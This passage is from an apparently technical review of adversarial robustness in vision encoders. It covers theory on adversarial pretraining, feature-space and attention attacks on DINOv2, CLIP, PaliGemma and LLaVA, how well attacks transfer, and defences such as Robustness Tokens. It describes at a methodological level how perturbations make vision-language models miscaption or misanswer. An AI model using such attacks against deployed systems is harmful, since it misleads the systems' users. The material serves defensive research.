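Kumano first proves that there is a single set of transformer weights, shared by all the tasks, whose excess robust error is with high probability at most a constant times 1/N, where N is the number of examples.

The theorem requires the number of layers, L, to be at least r, the number of distinct variances among the directions that contribute to μ. In the two-feature example, r is 2. The proof uses linear attention, which omits the softmax that ordinary transformers use to turn attention scores into positive weights. Each layer can then multiply by a matrix of averages over the examples, which for large N approaches a rotated copy of Σ + μμᵀ. One layer can produce a multiple of μ, a second can add a multiple of Σμ, and L layers can combine terms up to Σᴸ⁻¹μ. The best robust classifier needs r such terms. Fewer layers may be enough in practice,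 since a two-layer transformer came close to the best possible error in a simulation with r = 10.

The existence of good weights doesn't mean that training will find them. For a transformer adversarially pretrained on T tasks, the limit becomes

$$\text{excess robust error}\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{\sqrt T}+\frac1N .$$

The limit approaches zero only if both numbers grow. The transformer can't succeed by memorising old tasks, because a new random rotation practically never matches an earlier one. However, the theorem assumes that pretraining reaches the lowest possible training loss. Kumano proves this for gradient-based training only in a small case, with two layers, r of at most 2 and a single trainable matrix.

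Standard pretraining cannot match this result when r is 2 or more, even with unlimited tasks and examples. It learns the best weights for clean inputs, UΣ⁻¹μ, which point in a different direction from the robust weights. This leaves a fixed gap in robust error. If r is 1, the two directions coincide and standard pretraining is just as robust. Adversarial pretraining therefore has an advantage only when features differ in how much they vary.

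In a simulation with 100 dimensions, r = 10 and a budget of 0.8, Kumano pretrained ten-layer transformers on 1,000 tasks:

| Examples in the prompt | Standard: clean accuracy | Standard: robust accuracy | Adversarial: clean accuracy | Adversarial: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.6% | 63.5% | 84.8% | 67.8% |
| 100 | 98.0% | 45.1% | 93.6% | 76.6% |
| 1,000 | 98.4% | 45.1% | 94.0% | 77.6% |

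More examples made the standard transformer more accurate but less robust, probably because they let it estimate the faint features better and rely on them more. Its robust accuracy also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 13 points at 1,000 examples.

### Lower clean accuracy and more examples

The table also shows the first of two drawbacks that Kumano proves. Whenever r is at least 2 and the budget is above zero, adversarial pretraining lowers clean accuracy by a fixed amount, however much data is used. The same mismatch of directions causes this loss, since the best robust weights are not the best for clean inputs.

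The second drawback is a need for more examples. Kumano considers tasks with a large number of dimensions d, where the length of μ grows like √d and the attack cancels all but a constant amount of it. A single example is enough to come within a fixed distance of the best clean error, but coming equally close to the best robust error takes a number of examples proportional to √d. At 10,000 dimensions √d is 100, so the difference could be large.

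The transformer needs more examples under attack because of the error in the direction it estimates from them. One example gives a poor estimate, but clean classes are so far apart that the prediction is still correct. An attack leaves only a constant margin, and the estimation error reduces it by an amount proportional to √d/N, so the number of examples, N, has to grow with √d. A developer might therefore have to spend some of the savings in computing on labelling extra images for each task.

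### How far the theorem is from an image encoder

Kumano also tested six-layer transformers with softmax attention on pairs of image classes that were absent from pretraining, with 100 clean examples in each prompt. On Caltech-256, a set of object photographs, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 23.8 to 62.4 per cent and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0 to 74.6 per cent. On Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 27.6 to 52.8 per cent and clean accuracy fell from 77.4 to 67.0 per cent. Each test had equal numbers of both classes, so the robust accuracy on Tiny ImageNet is barely better than the 50 per cent that a model would score under any attack if it always predicted the same class.

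These transformers took 512 numbers per image from principal component analysis, a fixed linear summary of the pixels. The experiment therefore had no deep image encoder for an attacker to exploit. Encoders such as DINOv2 and CLIP depart from the theorem's assumptions in several ways:

- **Linear attention.** The theorem's transformer gives a score that is linear in the query, so a simple formula gives the worst perturbation. A real encoder has softmax attention and many other nonlinear steps between the pixels and the features.
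- **One family of tasks.** All of Kumano's tasks are equally hard and call for the same τ. Telling cats from lorries and telling two breeds of terrier apart are unlikely to call for the same trade-off.
- **A budget on total length.** Rotating a perturbation doesn't change its length. With a cap on each pixel, such as 8/255, some rotations of a task would be harder to defend than others.
- **Clean examples in a prompt.** Developers usually train a head on DINOv2's features instead of giving it labelled examples in a prompt. Where a system does learn from a prompt, an attacker may be able to alter the examples too. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, found that this could force a transformer to give an output of the attacker's choice, although adversarial training made it much harder.

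### The earlier single-layer result

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025) proved the first theorem of this kind in *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*. In each of their pretraining tasks, one input coordinate equals the label and all the others agree with it only weakly. The strong coordinate differs between tasks. New tasks can have several strong features of strength α, many weak ones of strength β, and some irrelevant ones.

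The one-layer transformer weights every feature equally after standard pretraining, but after adversarial pretraining it weights each feature by how well that feature agrees with the labels in the prompt. An attack of size β defeats the standard version once there are about α/β weak features for each strong one. The adversarially pretrained version fails only when that ratio reaches about (α/β)². With α = 160/255 and β = 8/255, the thresholds are 20 and 400 weak features per strong one, ignoring constant factors.

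With the one-layer design, adversarial pretraining can do no better than a transformer that outputs zero for every input when there are too many weak features, even though other classifiers would be robust on the same tasks. The guarantees also cover only the average margin, which is the average of the score times the correct label. A few very confident correct answers can keep that average positive while most answers are wrong.

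Kumano analyses the robust error itself instead of the average margin, and shows that with enough layers this error approaches the best possible value. The new theorem also allows any mix of feature strengths and any rotation. The earlier theorem by Kumano and colleagues was broader in other ways, because it let new tasks differ from the pretraining tasks in the number and strength of their features, and didn't require Gaussian data. In their tests on pairs of classes, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 4 to 72 per cent on MNIST (handwritten digits), but only from 21 to 34 per cent on CIFAR-10, where always giving the same answer would have scored 50.

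### One neuron, one feature

Xing and colleagues study linear probing on clean data, which is closer to the way developers use a shared image encoder. In their model, an image z is a mixture

$$z = Mx + \text{noise},$$

where x lists the strengths of d underlying features and M is a fixed orthogonal matrix that mixes them into pixels. Only about k of the d features are present in any one image, with k much smaller than d. The label depends on x. Each neuron in the pretrained layer takes a weighted sum of the pixels and passes it on only if it exceeds a threshold.

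The explanation builds on *Feature Purification* by Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), who proved that ordinary training of two-layer networks on similar data leaves a small "dense mixture" of many features in each neuron. The mixture does little harm on a clean image because few of its features are present. But an attacker can push all of them slightly at once, and the small effects add up. Adversarial training removes the mixture and leaves most of the neuron's weights as they were.

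Xing and colleagues calculate how much this purification helps. For a small attack, the rise in loss is proportional to the length of the part of the weight vector that the attacker can reach. If an image contains k of d features, all weights are 1, and each neuron responds to a single feature, only the neurons for those k features are active and the length is √k. If each neuron instead mixes m features, the length is about √(mk), and if all neurons are active, it is √d. With 1,000 features of which 10 are present, the length is 3.2 for pure neurons, 7.1 for neurons that mix five features, and 31.6 when all neurons are active.

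Many networks in this model have almost the lowest possible clean loss, including some with badly mixed neurons, but only networks in which nearly all the neurons are pure get close to the lowest adversarial loss. A similar result holds for contrastive learning, which trains the encoder without labels to give similar features to two views of one image and different features to different images. Here the pressure towards purity comes from the pairs of different images. If a feature is absent from an image, adding some of it to one view barely changes the similarity score between the two views, because the score multiplies the added amount by the zero in the other view. A different image may contain that feature, and then the same attack can change the score for that pair.

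The robustness then transfers to new tasks with the same M and equally sparse features, even if the labels are different. When every pretrained neuron is pure and the head is trained only on clean data, an attack of size ε raises the loss by order ε√k. Some encoders with the lowest possible clean pretraining loss allow a much larger rise. The argument has a small gap, because the theorem on adversarial training guarantees that *nearly* all neurons become pure, while the theorem on inheritance requires all of them to be.

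Xing and colleagues tested inheritance with a ResNet-18, a budget of 8/255 and a new last layer trained on clean CIFAR-10 images:

| Pretraining data | Pretraining method | Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 95.5% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, with labels | 84.7% | 42.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, contrastive | 83.1% | 39.3% |
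| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial, with labels | 64.9% | 10.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial, contrastive | 74.9% | 18.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial, with labels | 32.3% | 13.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial, contrastive | 77.4% | 15.0% |

The impressive robust accuracies come from pretraining and testing on the same dataset. When the pretraining data were different, robust accuracy was between 10.8 and 18.5 per cent, and always predicting the same class would score 10 per cent. Such a drop isn't inevitable, because the CIFAR-100 encoder that Nern and colleagues tested still had 42.2 per cent robust accuracy under the same attack budget. The purification theory doesn't explain why the two encoders differ so much.

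The theory's most doubtful assumption for real encoders is that M stays the same. A new dataset may contain features that did not need to be separated in pretraining, so neurons that are pure for the old data may be mixed for the new. The benefit also depends on sparsity, and Xing and colleagues acknowledge that pure neurons would not help if every image contained every feature. Their main theorems also limit the total length of the perturbation. If the limit is per pixel instead, the conclusion depends on M.

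Training the head on clean examples also left some robustness unused. On the CIFAR-10 encoders, training the last layer adversarially instead raised robust accuracy from 42.9 to 48.4 per cent after pretraining with labels, and from 39.3 to 46.2 per cent after contrastive pretraining. Zhao (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, holds that high robustness on a new task still requires adversarial training during fine-tuning. Replacing the usual multi-step attack with a one-step attack cut the time for this training to a quarter and lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.39 points at a budget of 8/255.

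### From contrastive loss to downstream loss

Zou and Liu (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, relate the loss that a developer can measure during pretraining to the robust loss on later tasks. They assume that images come from a set of hidden classes. Each training triple has an image x, a second image x⁺ from the same class, and a third image x⁻ from a class chosen at random. The attacker replaces x with the altered version x′ that maximises

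$$\ell\big(f(x')\cdot(f(x^+)-f(x^-))\big),$$

where f is the encoder and ℓ is a convex loss, such as the logistic loss, that falls as its argument rises. Let 𝓛_con be the average of this maximum, and let 𝓛_down be the average robust loss over all two-class tasks made from the hidden classes. Then, with high probability,

$$\mathcal L_{down}\;\leq\;\frac{\mathcal L_{con}-p\,\ell(0)+G_n}{1-p},$$

where p is the chance that two randomly chosen classes are the same, and G_n is a sampling error that shrinks like 1/√n with n triples.

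The proof uses a head whose weights for each class are the average of that class's clean features, so the head needs no adversarial training. Because ℓ is convex, the loss computed with these averages is no higher than the average loss over individual images x⁺ and x⁻. When x⁺ and x⁻ come from different classes, 𝓛_con is therefore at least the head's loss on the two-class task. When they come from the same class, the averages cancel and the loss is at least ℓ(0). Subtracting the same-class cases and rescaling gives the bound.

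Suppose there are ten equally common classes, so p is 0.1, and ℓ is the logistic loss in base 2, for which ℓ(0) is 1. If 𝓛_con is 0.5 and the sampling error is negligible, 𝓛_down is at most 0.44. Each wrong answer has a loss of at least 1, so the average error rate under attack is at most 44 per cent. Once 𝓛_con exceeds 0.55, the bound no longer rules out an error rate of 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. The bound applies to the average over tasks, so the error rate for two similar classes could be much higher.

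The sampling error is large for a deep encoder because it grows with the square of the product of the layers' weight limits. With ten layers and a limit of 2 on each, that factor is about a million, and a million triples reduce it only to about a thousand. The bound also covers only tasks made from classes that occurred in pretraining, so it doesn't apply to a new kind of image, let alone to segmentation or depth estimation. Zou and Liu also assume that contrastive training pairs two independent images of the same class, whereas in practice it usually pairs two crops of one photograph.

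In *Adversarially Robust Multi-task Representation Learning*, Watkins, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2024) allow the new task to have labels absent from pretraining. They prove that pooling data from many varied tasks reduces the number of examples needed to learn a robust predictor for the new task. But they also train the new head adversarially and assume that the images in every task come from the same distribution.

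## Experiments in which one attack on features breaks several tasks

The theorems bound the harm that a given movement of the features can do, but an ordinary public encoder comes with no limit on how far an attacker can move its features. Pulfer and colleagues tested how moving such an encoder's features as far as possible affects several tasks.

### Two heads on one frozen DINOv2

Pulfer and colleagues froze the smallest DINOv2 encoder (ViT-S, with 21 million parameters) and trained a classification head and a segmentation head on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs. They then attacked the validation images in five ways. Two attacks were task-specific, one for each head, and three were feature-space attacks on the class token, the patch tokens or both.

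The feature-space attacks looked for a small change to the image that turned its features away from their original direction. They measured direction from the average feature vector of a set of training images. Some encoders' features lie far from zero, so without this correction the features of even unrelated images can seem to point the same way. In a separate test on DINOv2, the correction made little difference, lowering accuracy under attack from 0.4 to 0.2 per cent.

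Every attack had the same target distortion of 40 decibels, so differences in damage should come mainly from what the attacker aimed at. The table also gives results for ViT-B, an encoder about four times as large.

| Attack aimed at | ViT-S: classification accuracy | ViT-S: segmentation mIoU | ViT-B: classification accuracy | ViT-B: segmentation mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean images) | 96.3 | 81.4 | 97.0 | 80.8 |
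| Class token | 7.9 | 19.2 | 11.8 | 23.5 |
| Patch tokens | 0.1 | 11.6 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| Class and patch tokens | 2.0 | 13.3 | 2.1 | 11.8 |
| Classification head | 0.0 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 14.1 |
| Segmentation head | 40.6 | 9.2 | 43.9 | 8.9 |

The patch-token attack ruined both tasks without using either task's head. Ordinary damage to the image did far less harm. On ViT-S, scores on the two tasks were still 95.8 and 81.2 after strong JPEG compression, and 88.5 and 65.7 even after the image was rotated 90 degrees.

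The task-specific attacks transferred unevenly. The attack on the classification head lowered segmentation to 19.8, but the attack on the segmentation head left classification at 40.6. This may be partly because segmentation also requires labelling each region. If a head outlines a horse perfectly but labels it "cow", those pixels count as wrong. In several of the examples Pulfer and colleagues show, the classification attack mostly changed a region's class and hardly changed its outline. The segmentation attack left the predicted class of the whole image unchanged in three of the six examples.

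### Measuring a feature-space attack against a task-specific one

To compare attacks across tasks with different scores, Pulfer and colleagues define the relative efficiency of an attack as

$$\eta = 100\times\frac{P_{\text{attack}}-P_{\text{clean}}}{P_{\text{specific}}-P_{\text{clean}}},$$

where P is the score on the task and "specific" refers to the attack built for that task. A value of 0 means no damage, and 100 means as much damage as the task-specific attack did. For the patch-token attack on ViT-S segmentation, η is (11.6 − 81.4)/(9.2 − 81.4), or 97 per cent. The class-token attack reached 86 per cent on the same task. The segmentation attack had a relative efficiency of only 58 per cent on classification, compared with 85 per cent the other way round.

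The measure is reliable only if the task-specific attack in the denominator is close to the best available. The patch-token attack scored 102 per cent on ViT-B segmentation, which shows that the segmentation attack was not the best available, because an attacker who has the head can also use any perturbation that works without it. Pulfer and colleagues also give two different scores for the segmentation attack on ViT-S, 9.2 in one table and 11.8 in another. Using 11.8 raises the 97 per cent to slightly more than 100.

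Results also vary between encoders. In a test of 18 encoders on photographs from ten ImageNet classes, DINOv2 ViT-S kept 0.4 per cent accuracy after the feature-space attack and 5.3 per cent after the classification attack. The ViT-H version of I-JEPA, an encoder that learns by predicting the features of hidden image regions, kept 25.2 per cent after the feature-space attack and 5.2 per cent after the classification attack. The feature-space attack is about as good as a task-specific attack against DINOv2 on these two tasks, but it is clearly weaker against I-JEPA.

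### Why patch tokens are the better target

Moving patch tokens harms segmentation more than moving the class token does, as expected, since a segmentation head works on patch tokens. More surprisingly, the patch-token attack also did more harm to classification.

In a separate run on ViT-S, Pulfer and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between the original and attacked class tokens. The class-token attack reduced it to −0.8, where −1 is a complete reversal, and reduced accuracy to 7.5 per cent. The patch-token attack turned the class token much less, to −0.3, but reduced accuracy to 0.1 per cent. If the classification head also uses the average of the patch tokens, as some DINOv2 heads do, the class-token attack may have damaged that part of the input less than the patch-token attack did. The patch-token attack may also have moved the class token less far but in a more harmful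 direction.

Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue mathematically in *VEAttack* that class-token attacks are weak. In a single attention layer, the class token is roughly an average over n patch tokens, so each patch contributes about 1/n of it. An attacker who works backwards from the class token therefore changes each patch only slightly. They derive that when the class token moves a distance of 1, the patch tokens together move at most about 3/√n. For the CLIP encoder in LLaVA, which has 256 patches, this limit is about 0.19.

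The derivation assumes that attention is spread almost evenly over the patches, that the earlier layers pass the perturbation on without changing its size, and that a certain weight matrix magnifies its input by a factor of about 1. Mei and colleagues measured that factor as 1.23, which would raise the limit from 0.19 to about 0.25. Because the result depends on these assumptions, it is better read as an explanation than as a guarantee.

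Their experiments are consistent with this. They attacked LLaVA's encoder with a budget of 4/255 and scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people. A class-token attack lowered the score from 115.5 to 25.5, a patch-token attack lowered it to 7.1, and an attack on both lowered it to 10.5. Pulfer and colleagues also found the combined attack weaker than the patch-token attack alone, perhaps because it splits a limited budget between two aims.

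Going by the DINOv2 figures above, a patch-token attack would be a harder test of a defence than the class-token attack that Kowalczuk and colleagues use when the task is classification.

The attack's effect also depends on which layer it targets. When Pulfer and colleagues attacked the class token in the sixth of the encoder's twelve layers, classification accuracy stayed at 91.1 per cent, but attacking it in the third layer reduced accuracy to 27.1 per cent. They have no explanation for why attacks on the middle layers are weak.

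### Retrieval, captions and questions

Pulfer and colleagues also tried feature-space attacks on tasks that use no trained linear head, again at 40 decibels.

- **Image retrieval.** The system looks for other photographs of the same Oxford building by comparing DINOv2 features directly. On the easy queries, mean average precision (a score for how high the right photographs rank, out of 100) fell from 82.1 to 0.6 with ViT-S. The largest encoder, ViT-G, fell from 85.2 to 7.4, so size helped a little.
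- **Zero-shot classification.** CLIP's accuracy on ImageNetV2, a test set with 1,000 classes, fell from 55.95 to 0.03 per cent.
- **Captioning.** PaliGemma joins an image encoder called SigLIP to a language model called Gemma. An attack on SigLIP alone cut the CIDEr score from 131.4 to 16.4. PaliGemma described three dogs sniffing near a fire hydrant as a cat eating a dead mouse.
- **Question answering.** PaliGemma's accuracy fell from 72.5 to 38.7 per cent on questions about numbers, and from 76.9 to 41.6 per cent on questions with open answers. On yes-or-no questions it fell only from 95.9 to 76.0, probably because a model can often guess the answer from the question.

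Even a weaker attack, at 45 decibels (a root-mean-square change of about 1.4 levels out of 255), lowered the captioning CIDEr score to 33.0.

They also attacked Segment Anything, a model that outlines whatever object the user points to. For this model, they show only example pictures of damaged outlines, so we can't tell how often the attack works.

These tests used three different encoders, and each needed its own perturbations, so they show that the same *method* works on many tasks. The PASCAL VOC experiment supports the stronger claim that one altered image can make two heads fail at once.

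Mei and colleagues provide a similar comparison for LLaVA, where captioning and question answering share the language model as well as the encoder. Even so, task-specific attacks carried over only in part:

| Attack aimed at | Captioning (CIDEr) | Question answering (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean images) | 115.5 | 74.5 |
| Captions | 13.1 | 45.9 |
| Answers | 58.5 | 25.3 |
| Patch tokens | 7.1 | 38.4 |

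On both question answering and captioning, the patch-token attack did more damage than the attack built for the other task. It did less damage to question answering than the attack built for that task, which reduced the score to 25.3 per cent, compared with 38.4 per cent for the patch-token attack. On captioning, a stronger task-specific attack reduced the CIDEr score to 3.1, which was also lower than the score under the patch-token attack.

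### Attacking the attention pattern

An attacker can also target the attention pattern inside the encoder, which records how much weight each patch token gives to every other one. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) introduces an attack that reduces the overlap between the clean and attacked patterns in the last layer, so that patches stop drawing on the parts of the image they normally rely on. A second version moves the features, and a third does both. None of the three uses labels, text or a head.

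They tested the three versions on five kinds of task. For classification and retrieval, the table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. For the other tasks, it gives the score after the attack, and for depth a higher score means more damage.

| Task and measure | Encoder | Budget | Clean | Attention | Features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, success rate | ViT-B/16 | 2/255 | – | 86.4% | 97.9% | 98.4% |
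| Finding a caption for an image, success rate | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 2/255 | – | 97.1% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Captioning, CIDEr | CLIP ViT-L | 8/255 | 129.1 | 7.9 | 19.4 | 7.2 |
| Segmentation, mIoU | DINOv2 ViT-S | 8/255 | 42.0 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Depth, root mean square error | DINOv2 ViT-S | 8/255 | 0.49 | 1.50 | 1.44 | 1.46 |

Silva and colleagues conclude that tasks which depend on the overall content of an image are harmed more by shifts in the features than by changes in attention, and that the reverse holds for tasks which depend on spatial detail. The table fits this, though the depth difference is small on ViT-S (on ViT-B it was larger, 1.35 against 1.07). However, the two groups of tasks also differ in encoder and budget, so the type of task may not fully explain the results.

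Depth estimation also showed the largest loss in effectiveness from attacking without knowledge of the task head. The depth-specific attack from Kowalczuk and colleagues raised the error to 2.60. By the relative-efficiency formula, the attention attack was only 48 per cent as effective on ViT-S and 39 per cent on ViT-B. On segmentation, however, it slightly outperformed the task-specific attack, which left an mIoU of 1.0.

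### Attacks rarely carry to another encoder

Pulfer and colleagues tested whether a perturbation made for one encoder also works on others, which would extend the risk well beyond the users of any single model. They attacked each of their 18 encoders in turn and gave the altered images to the other 17, for a total of 306 pairs. The feature-space attack brought the second encoder's classification accuracy below 50 per cent in only two pairs. In both, the second encoder was a smaller version of the first.

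Attacks on one encoder often had little effect even on closely related encoders. DINOv2 ViT-B still scored 82.6 per cent under an attack on DINOv2 ViT-S, compared with 90.5 per cent on clean images. Attacks on an encoder also lost most of their effect after that encoder was fully fine-tuned.

Task-specific attacks transferred between encoders somewhat more often, with 18 pairs below 50 per cent. The feature-space attack therefore transfers better between tasks but worse between encoders. A plausible reason is that two encoders with classification heads share the same classes, whereas their features have no common coordinates.

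Silva and colleagues saw the same thing with image-text retrieval. Their combined attack succeeded on about 99 per cent of the Flickr30K images against the CLIP model it was made for, but its success rate on the same task was between 2 and 7 per cent against three other models. The rates were higher in *Backbone is All You Need* (2026), which studies detectors built on frozen encoders to identify AI-generated images. Attacks made on DINOv2 fooled the CLIP-based detector 31 per cent of the time, and attacks between CLIP and Swin, another kind of vision transformer, succeeded about 56 per cent of the time.

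This protection depends on the attacker's budget and method. Pulfer and colleagues attacked the features of the iBOT encoder at 32 decibels, a root-mean-square change of about 6.4 levels, and tested the images on DINOv2 ViT-B. Accuracy was 85.5 per cent after ordinary projected gradient descent, but 39.2 per cent after a method designed to transfer between models. Other attacks are also designed to transfer. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes a single perturbation that works across images, CLIP models and tasks, and Zhang et al. (2025), in *Anyattack*, report success against commercial systems including Google Gemini and OpenAI's GPT. Such attacks can be easier to see. In a comparison by Mei and colleagues, Anyattack left recognisable outlines of fruit on a picture of a leaf.

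*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) took attacks made on ordinary CLIP, with a budget of 4/255, and tested them on question-answering systems. The attacks succeeded 35 per cent of the time when the systems used ordinary CLIP, and at most 0.6 per cent of the time when they used any of three hardened versions. Resistance to attacks made on the ordinary version of an encoder is therefore only weak evidence that the hardened version is robust.

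Attacks transferred well in the other direction, from a hardened encoder to an ordinary one. Mei and colleagues made perturbations on the hardened CLIP from Schlarmann and colleagues, with a budget of 8/255, and gave the images to LLaVA with ordinary CLIP. The caption score fell from 115.5 to 38.7. They argue that fine noise hardly moves a hardened encoder's features, so a successful attack must disturb the image's content more broadly, and such changes also work on other encoders. Publishing a hardened encoder could therefore help its users while giving attackers a better tool against anyone still using the ordinary one.

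### A shared weakness without a shared cure

There is strong evidence that the task heads on an unprotected encoder share a weakness. An attacker who knows nothing about the tasks can alter a single image so that several of them fail.

Removing this weakness would not necessarily protect all the tasks. Although an attacker needs only one perturbation that harms every task, a defender has to rule out every perturbation that harms any of them, including those that move the features only a little.

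The experiments on ordinary encoders provide almost no evidence about such small movements. When the class token points nearly the opposite way, most heads will fail whatever they were trained for. On a hardened encoder the features move much less, so whether each head fails depends more on the direction of the movement. Task-specific perturbations can be quite selective even on ordinary DINOv2, where the segmentation attack left two in five images correctly classified.

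## Defences tested against attackers who hold only the public encoder

A perturbation computed on the public encoder succeeds only if it also works on the developer's private version, so it is easier to defend against than one computed on the private version itself.

Keeping a model private does not fully protect it if it was adapted from a public encoder. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026), which concerns encoders for brain recordings (EEG), explains that the private model may keep part of the public encoder's representation, so perturbations computed on the public encoder can still mislead the private model. Robustness Tokens and ZePAD, a later method, are each meant to be applied once and block these attacks across many tasks.

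### Ten secret tokens

Pulfer and colleagues freeze all the encoder's weights and train only ten extra tokens, called Robustness Tokens, whereas methods such as DeACL retrain the encoder. The Robustness Tokens join the class token and the patch tokens at the input and can influence all the features through self-attention. The system discards their outputs after the last layer, so the heads receive the same kinds of token as before.

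Each training step works as follows:

1. The trainer attacks a batch of images on the original encoder, without the extra tokens. The attack takes 30 steps of projected gradient descent to turn the features away from their original direction, with a budget of 8/255 and a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 40 decibels.
2. The original encoder processes the clean images, and its features become the target.
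3. The encoder with the extra tokens processes both the clean and the attacked images. The trainer adjusts the tokens to bring both sets of features closer to the target.

In symbols, the trainer looks for tokens r that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\cos\big(f([r,x]),\,f(x)\big)+\cos\big(f([r,x^{adv}]),\,f(x)\big)\Big],$$

where f is the frozen encoder, x is the clean image, x^adv is the attacked one and [r, x] is the input sequence with the tokens added. The first term keeps clean features unchanged, and the second pulls attacked features back to where the clean ones were. The highest possible total is 2. Neither term contains a label or a head.

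Training levels off within 200 steps of eight images each, so 1,600 ImageNet photographs are enough. For the smallest DINOv2, the ten tokens contain 3,840 numbers, compared with 21 million weights in the encoder. A single token corrected most of the change in the features' direction, and using more than ten brought little further improvement.

### Classification and segmentation under attack

Pulfer and colleagues then trained linear heads for classification on ImageNet and segmentation on ADE20K, a set of everyday scenes. In the table below, feature similarity is the average cosine similarity between clean and attacked features under a feature-space attack. The attacked scores come from task-specific attacks on each head. All attacks were public-copy attacks, computed on the encoder without its extra tokens.

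| Encoder | Feature similarity | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Clean mIoU | Attacked mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 0.09 | 80.0 | 0.0 | 41.0 | 2.8 |
| DINOv2-S with tokens | 0.93 | 78.5 | 31.9 | 40.6 | 24.6 |
| DINOv2-B | 0.05 | 83.4 | 0.0 | 45.1 | 3.1 |
| DINOv2-B with tokens | 0.92 | 83.1 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 23.4 |
| DINOv2-L | 0.06 | 85.5 | 0.3 | 45.1 | 4.5 |
| DINOv2-L with tokens | 0.89 | 84.2 | 62.9 | 45.5 | 21.2 |
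| DINOv2-G | 0.12 | 85.2 | 0.3 | 46.6 | 4.7 |
| DINOv2-G with tokens | 0.89 | 85.6 | 63.1 | 47.2 | 23.3 |

The robustness transferred from features to tasks. The tokens were trained without any task's loss, yet they restored much of the score on both tasks, with almost no loss of performance on clean images. With DINOv2-G, accuracy under attack rose from 0.3 to 63.1 per cent, and mIoU under attack rose from 4.7 to 23.3.

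Larger encoders benefited more in classification but not in segmentation. In classification with tokens, DINOv2-S kept 41 per cent of its clean accuracy under attack and DINOv2-G kept 74 per cent. In segmentation, DINOv2-S kept 61 per cent of its clean score and DINOv2-G kept 49 per cent.

Average similarity predicts neither result well. DINOv2-S had the highest similarity but the lowest attacked accuracy. One reason may be that similarity was measured under the feature-space attack, not the task-specific ones. A similarity of 0.89 is also a larger change than it seems, because it corresponds to an angle of 27 degrees, and a vector that turns this far moves by nearly half its length.

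To test the tokens against attacks unlike those used in training, Pulfer and colleagues also ran AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks that needs no tuning. With tokens, accuracy was 29.5 per cent for DINOv2-S, 46.4 for DINOv2-B and 60.1 for DINOv2-L, only 2 to 4 points lower than in the table. AutoAttack is normally a demanding test because it is run against the defended model. Here it was run against the undefended one, so the result shows only that the tokens counteract several kinds of perturbation made for the public encoder.

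The method also stabilised the features of other encoders. Similarity under attack rose from −0.02 to 0.86 for the base-sized OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and from 0.16 to 0.74 for DeiT-III, a transformer trained on labelled images. Pulfer and colleagues measured these values on the last training batches and did not test any task on these two encoders.

### Massive activations

Pulfer and colleagues suspect that ten tokens are enough because attacks exploit massive activations, a handful of values inside large transformers that are far larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports these values in vision transformers too. In the large versions of CLIP and DINOv2, they appear in different patch tokens from image to image. In a version of DINOv2 with registers, which are extra tokens learned during pretraining, they appear in one fixed register.

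These values seem to work as a constant that the attention calculation relies on, and performance drops when researchers set them to zero. An attack that shrinks them could therefore disturb the whole network.

To check this, Pulfer and colleagues plotted the largest value in each layer for one clean image and its attacked copy. In DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, the attack made the huge values much smaller. Adding the tokens returned them to normal in DINOv2 and made them even larger than normal in OpenCLIP. In DeiT-III, the attack instead increased the largest value, mostly in the last few layers.

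This is weak evidence for a cause, because the plots cover a single image and the tokens also protect smaller encoders that have no massive activations. The activations might shrink as a side effect of some other disturbance. A better test would be to restore them in an attacked image and see whether the prediction recovers. On their conference poster, Pulfer and colleagues say more cautiously that attacks "often seem to exploit" these activations.

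### An attacker who trains tokens too

The poster also states the main condition, that the tokens improve robustness when the developer keeps them secret. None of the attacks that the paper calls white-box accounted for the tokens.

Pulfer and colleagues concede that an attacker could train substitute tokens, since training is quick, and use them to compute a better attack. But they argue that the attacker would have to guess how many tokens the developer used, their values and which layers contain them.

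How much protection this gives depends on whether different sets of tokens correct the features in different ways. If they all make roughly the same correction, an attack that defeats the substitutes will probably defeat the real ones. An attacker could also train many sets and look for a perturbation that works against all of them. If the sets do differ, the developer could replace leaked tokens with only another 200 training steps.

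A student project at Yale offers a little evidence on this. In *Building Trustworthy Vision Transformers*, Gani, Phanse and Srikanth trained their own tokens for DINOv2 and got similar results, with accuracies under attack of 30.2, 45.2 and 60.4 per cent for the small, base and large encoders. The base encoder's accuracy stayed between 42.3 and 46.6 per cent with 1, 5, 10 or 20 tokens, so an attacker may not need to guess the right number of tokens. It is still unknown whether the substitutes would resemble the originals closely enough.

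The project's results also suggest that a developer could add the tokens without changing existing heads. Heads trained on the ordinary encoder worked almost as well as heads trained with the tokens in place. Their accuracies under attack were 26.3, 42.5 and 58.7 per cent.

Gani and colleagues also computed their attacks on the unprotected encoder. No published experiment appears to have attacked DINOv2 with its Robustness Tokens in place, so nobody knows how much of the 63.1 per cent would remain under an attack that takes the tokens into account.

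### Gen-AF, which hardens each task separately

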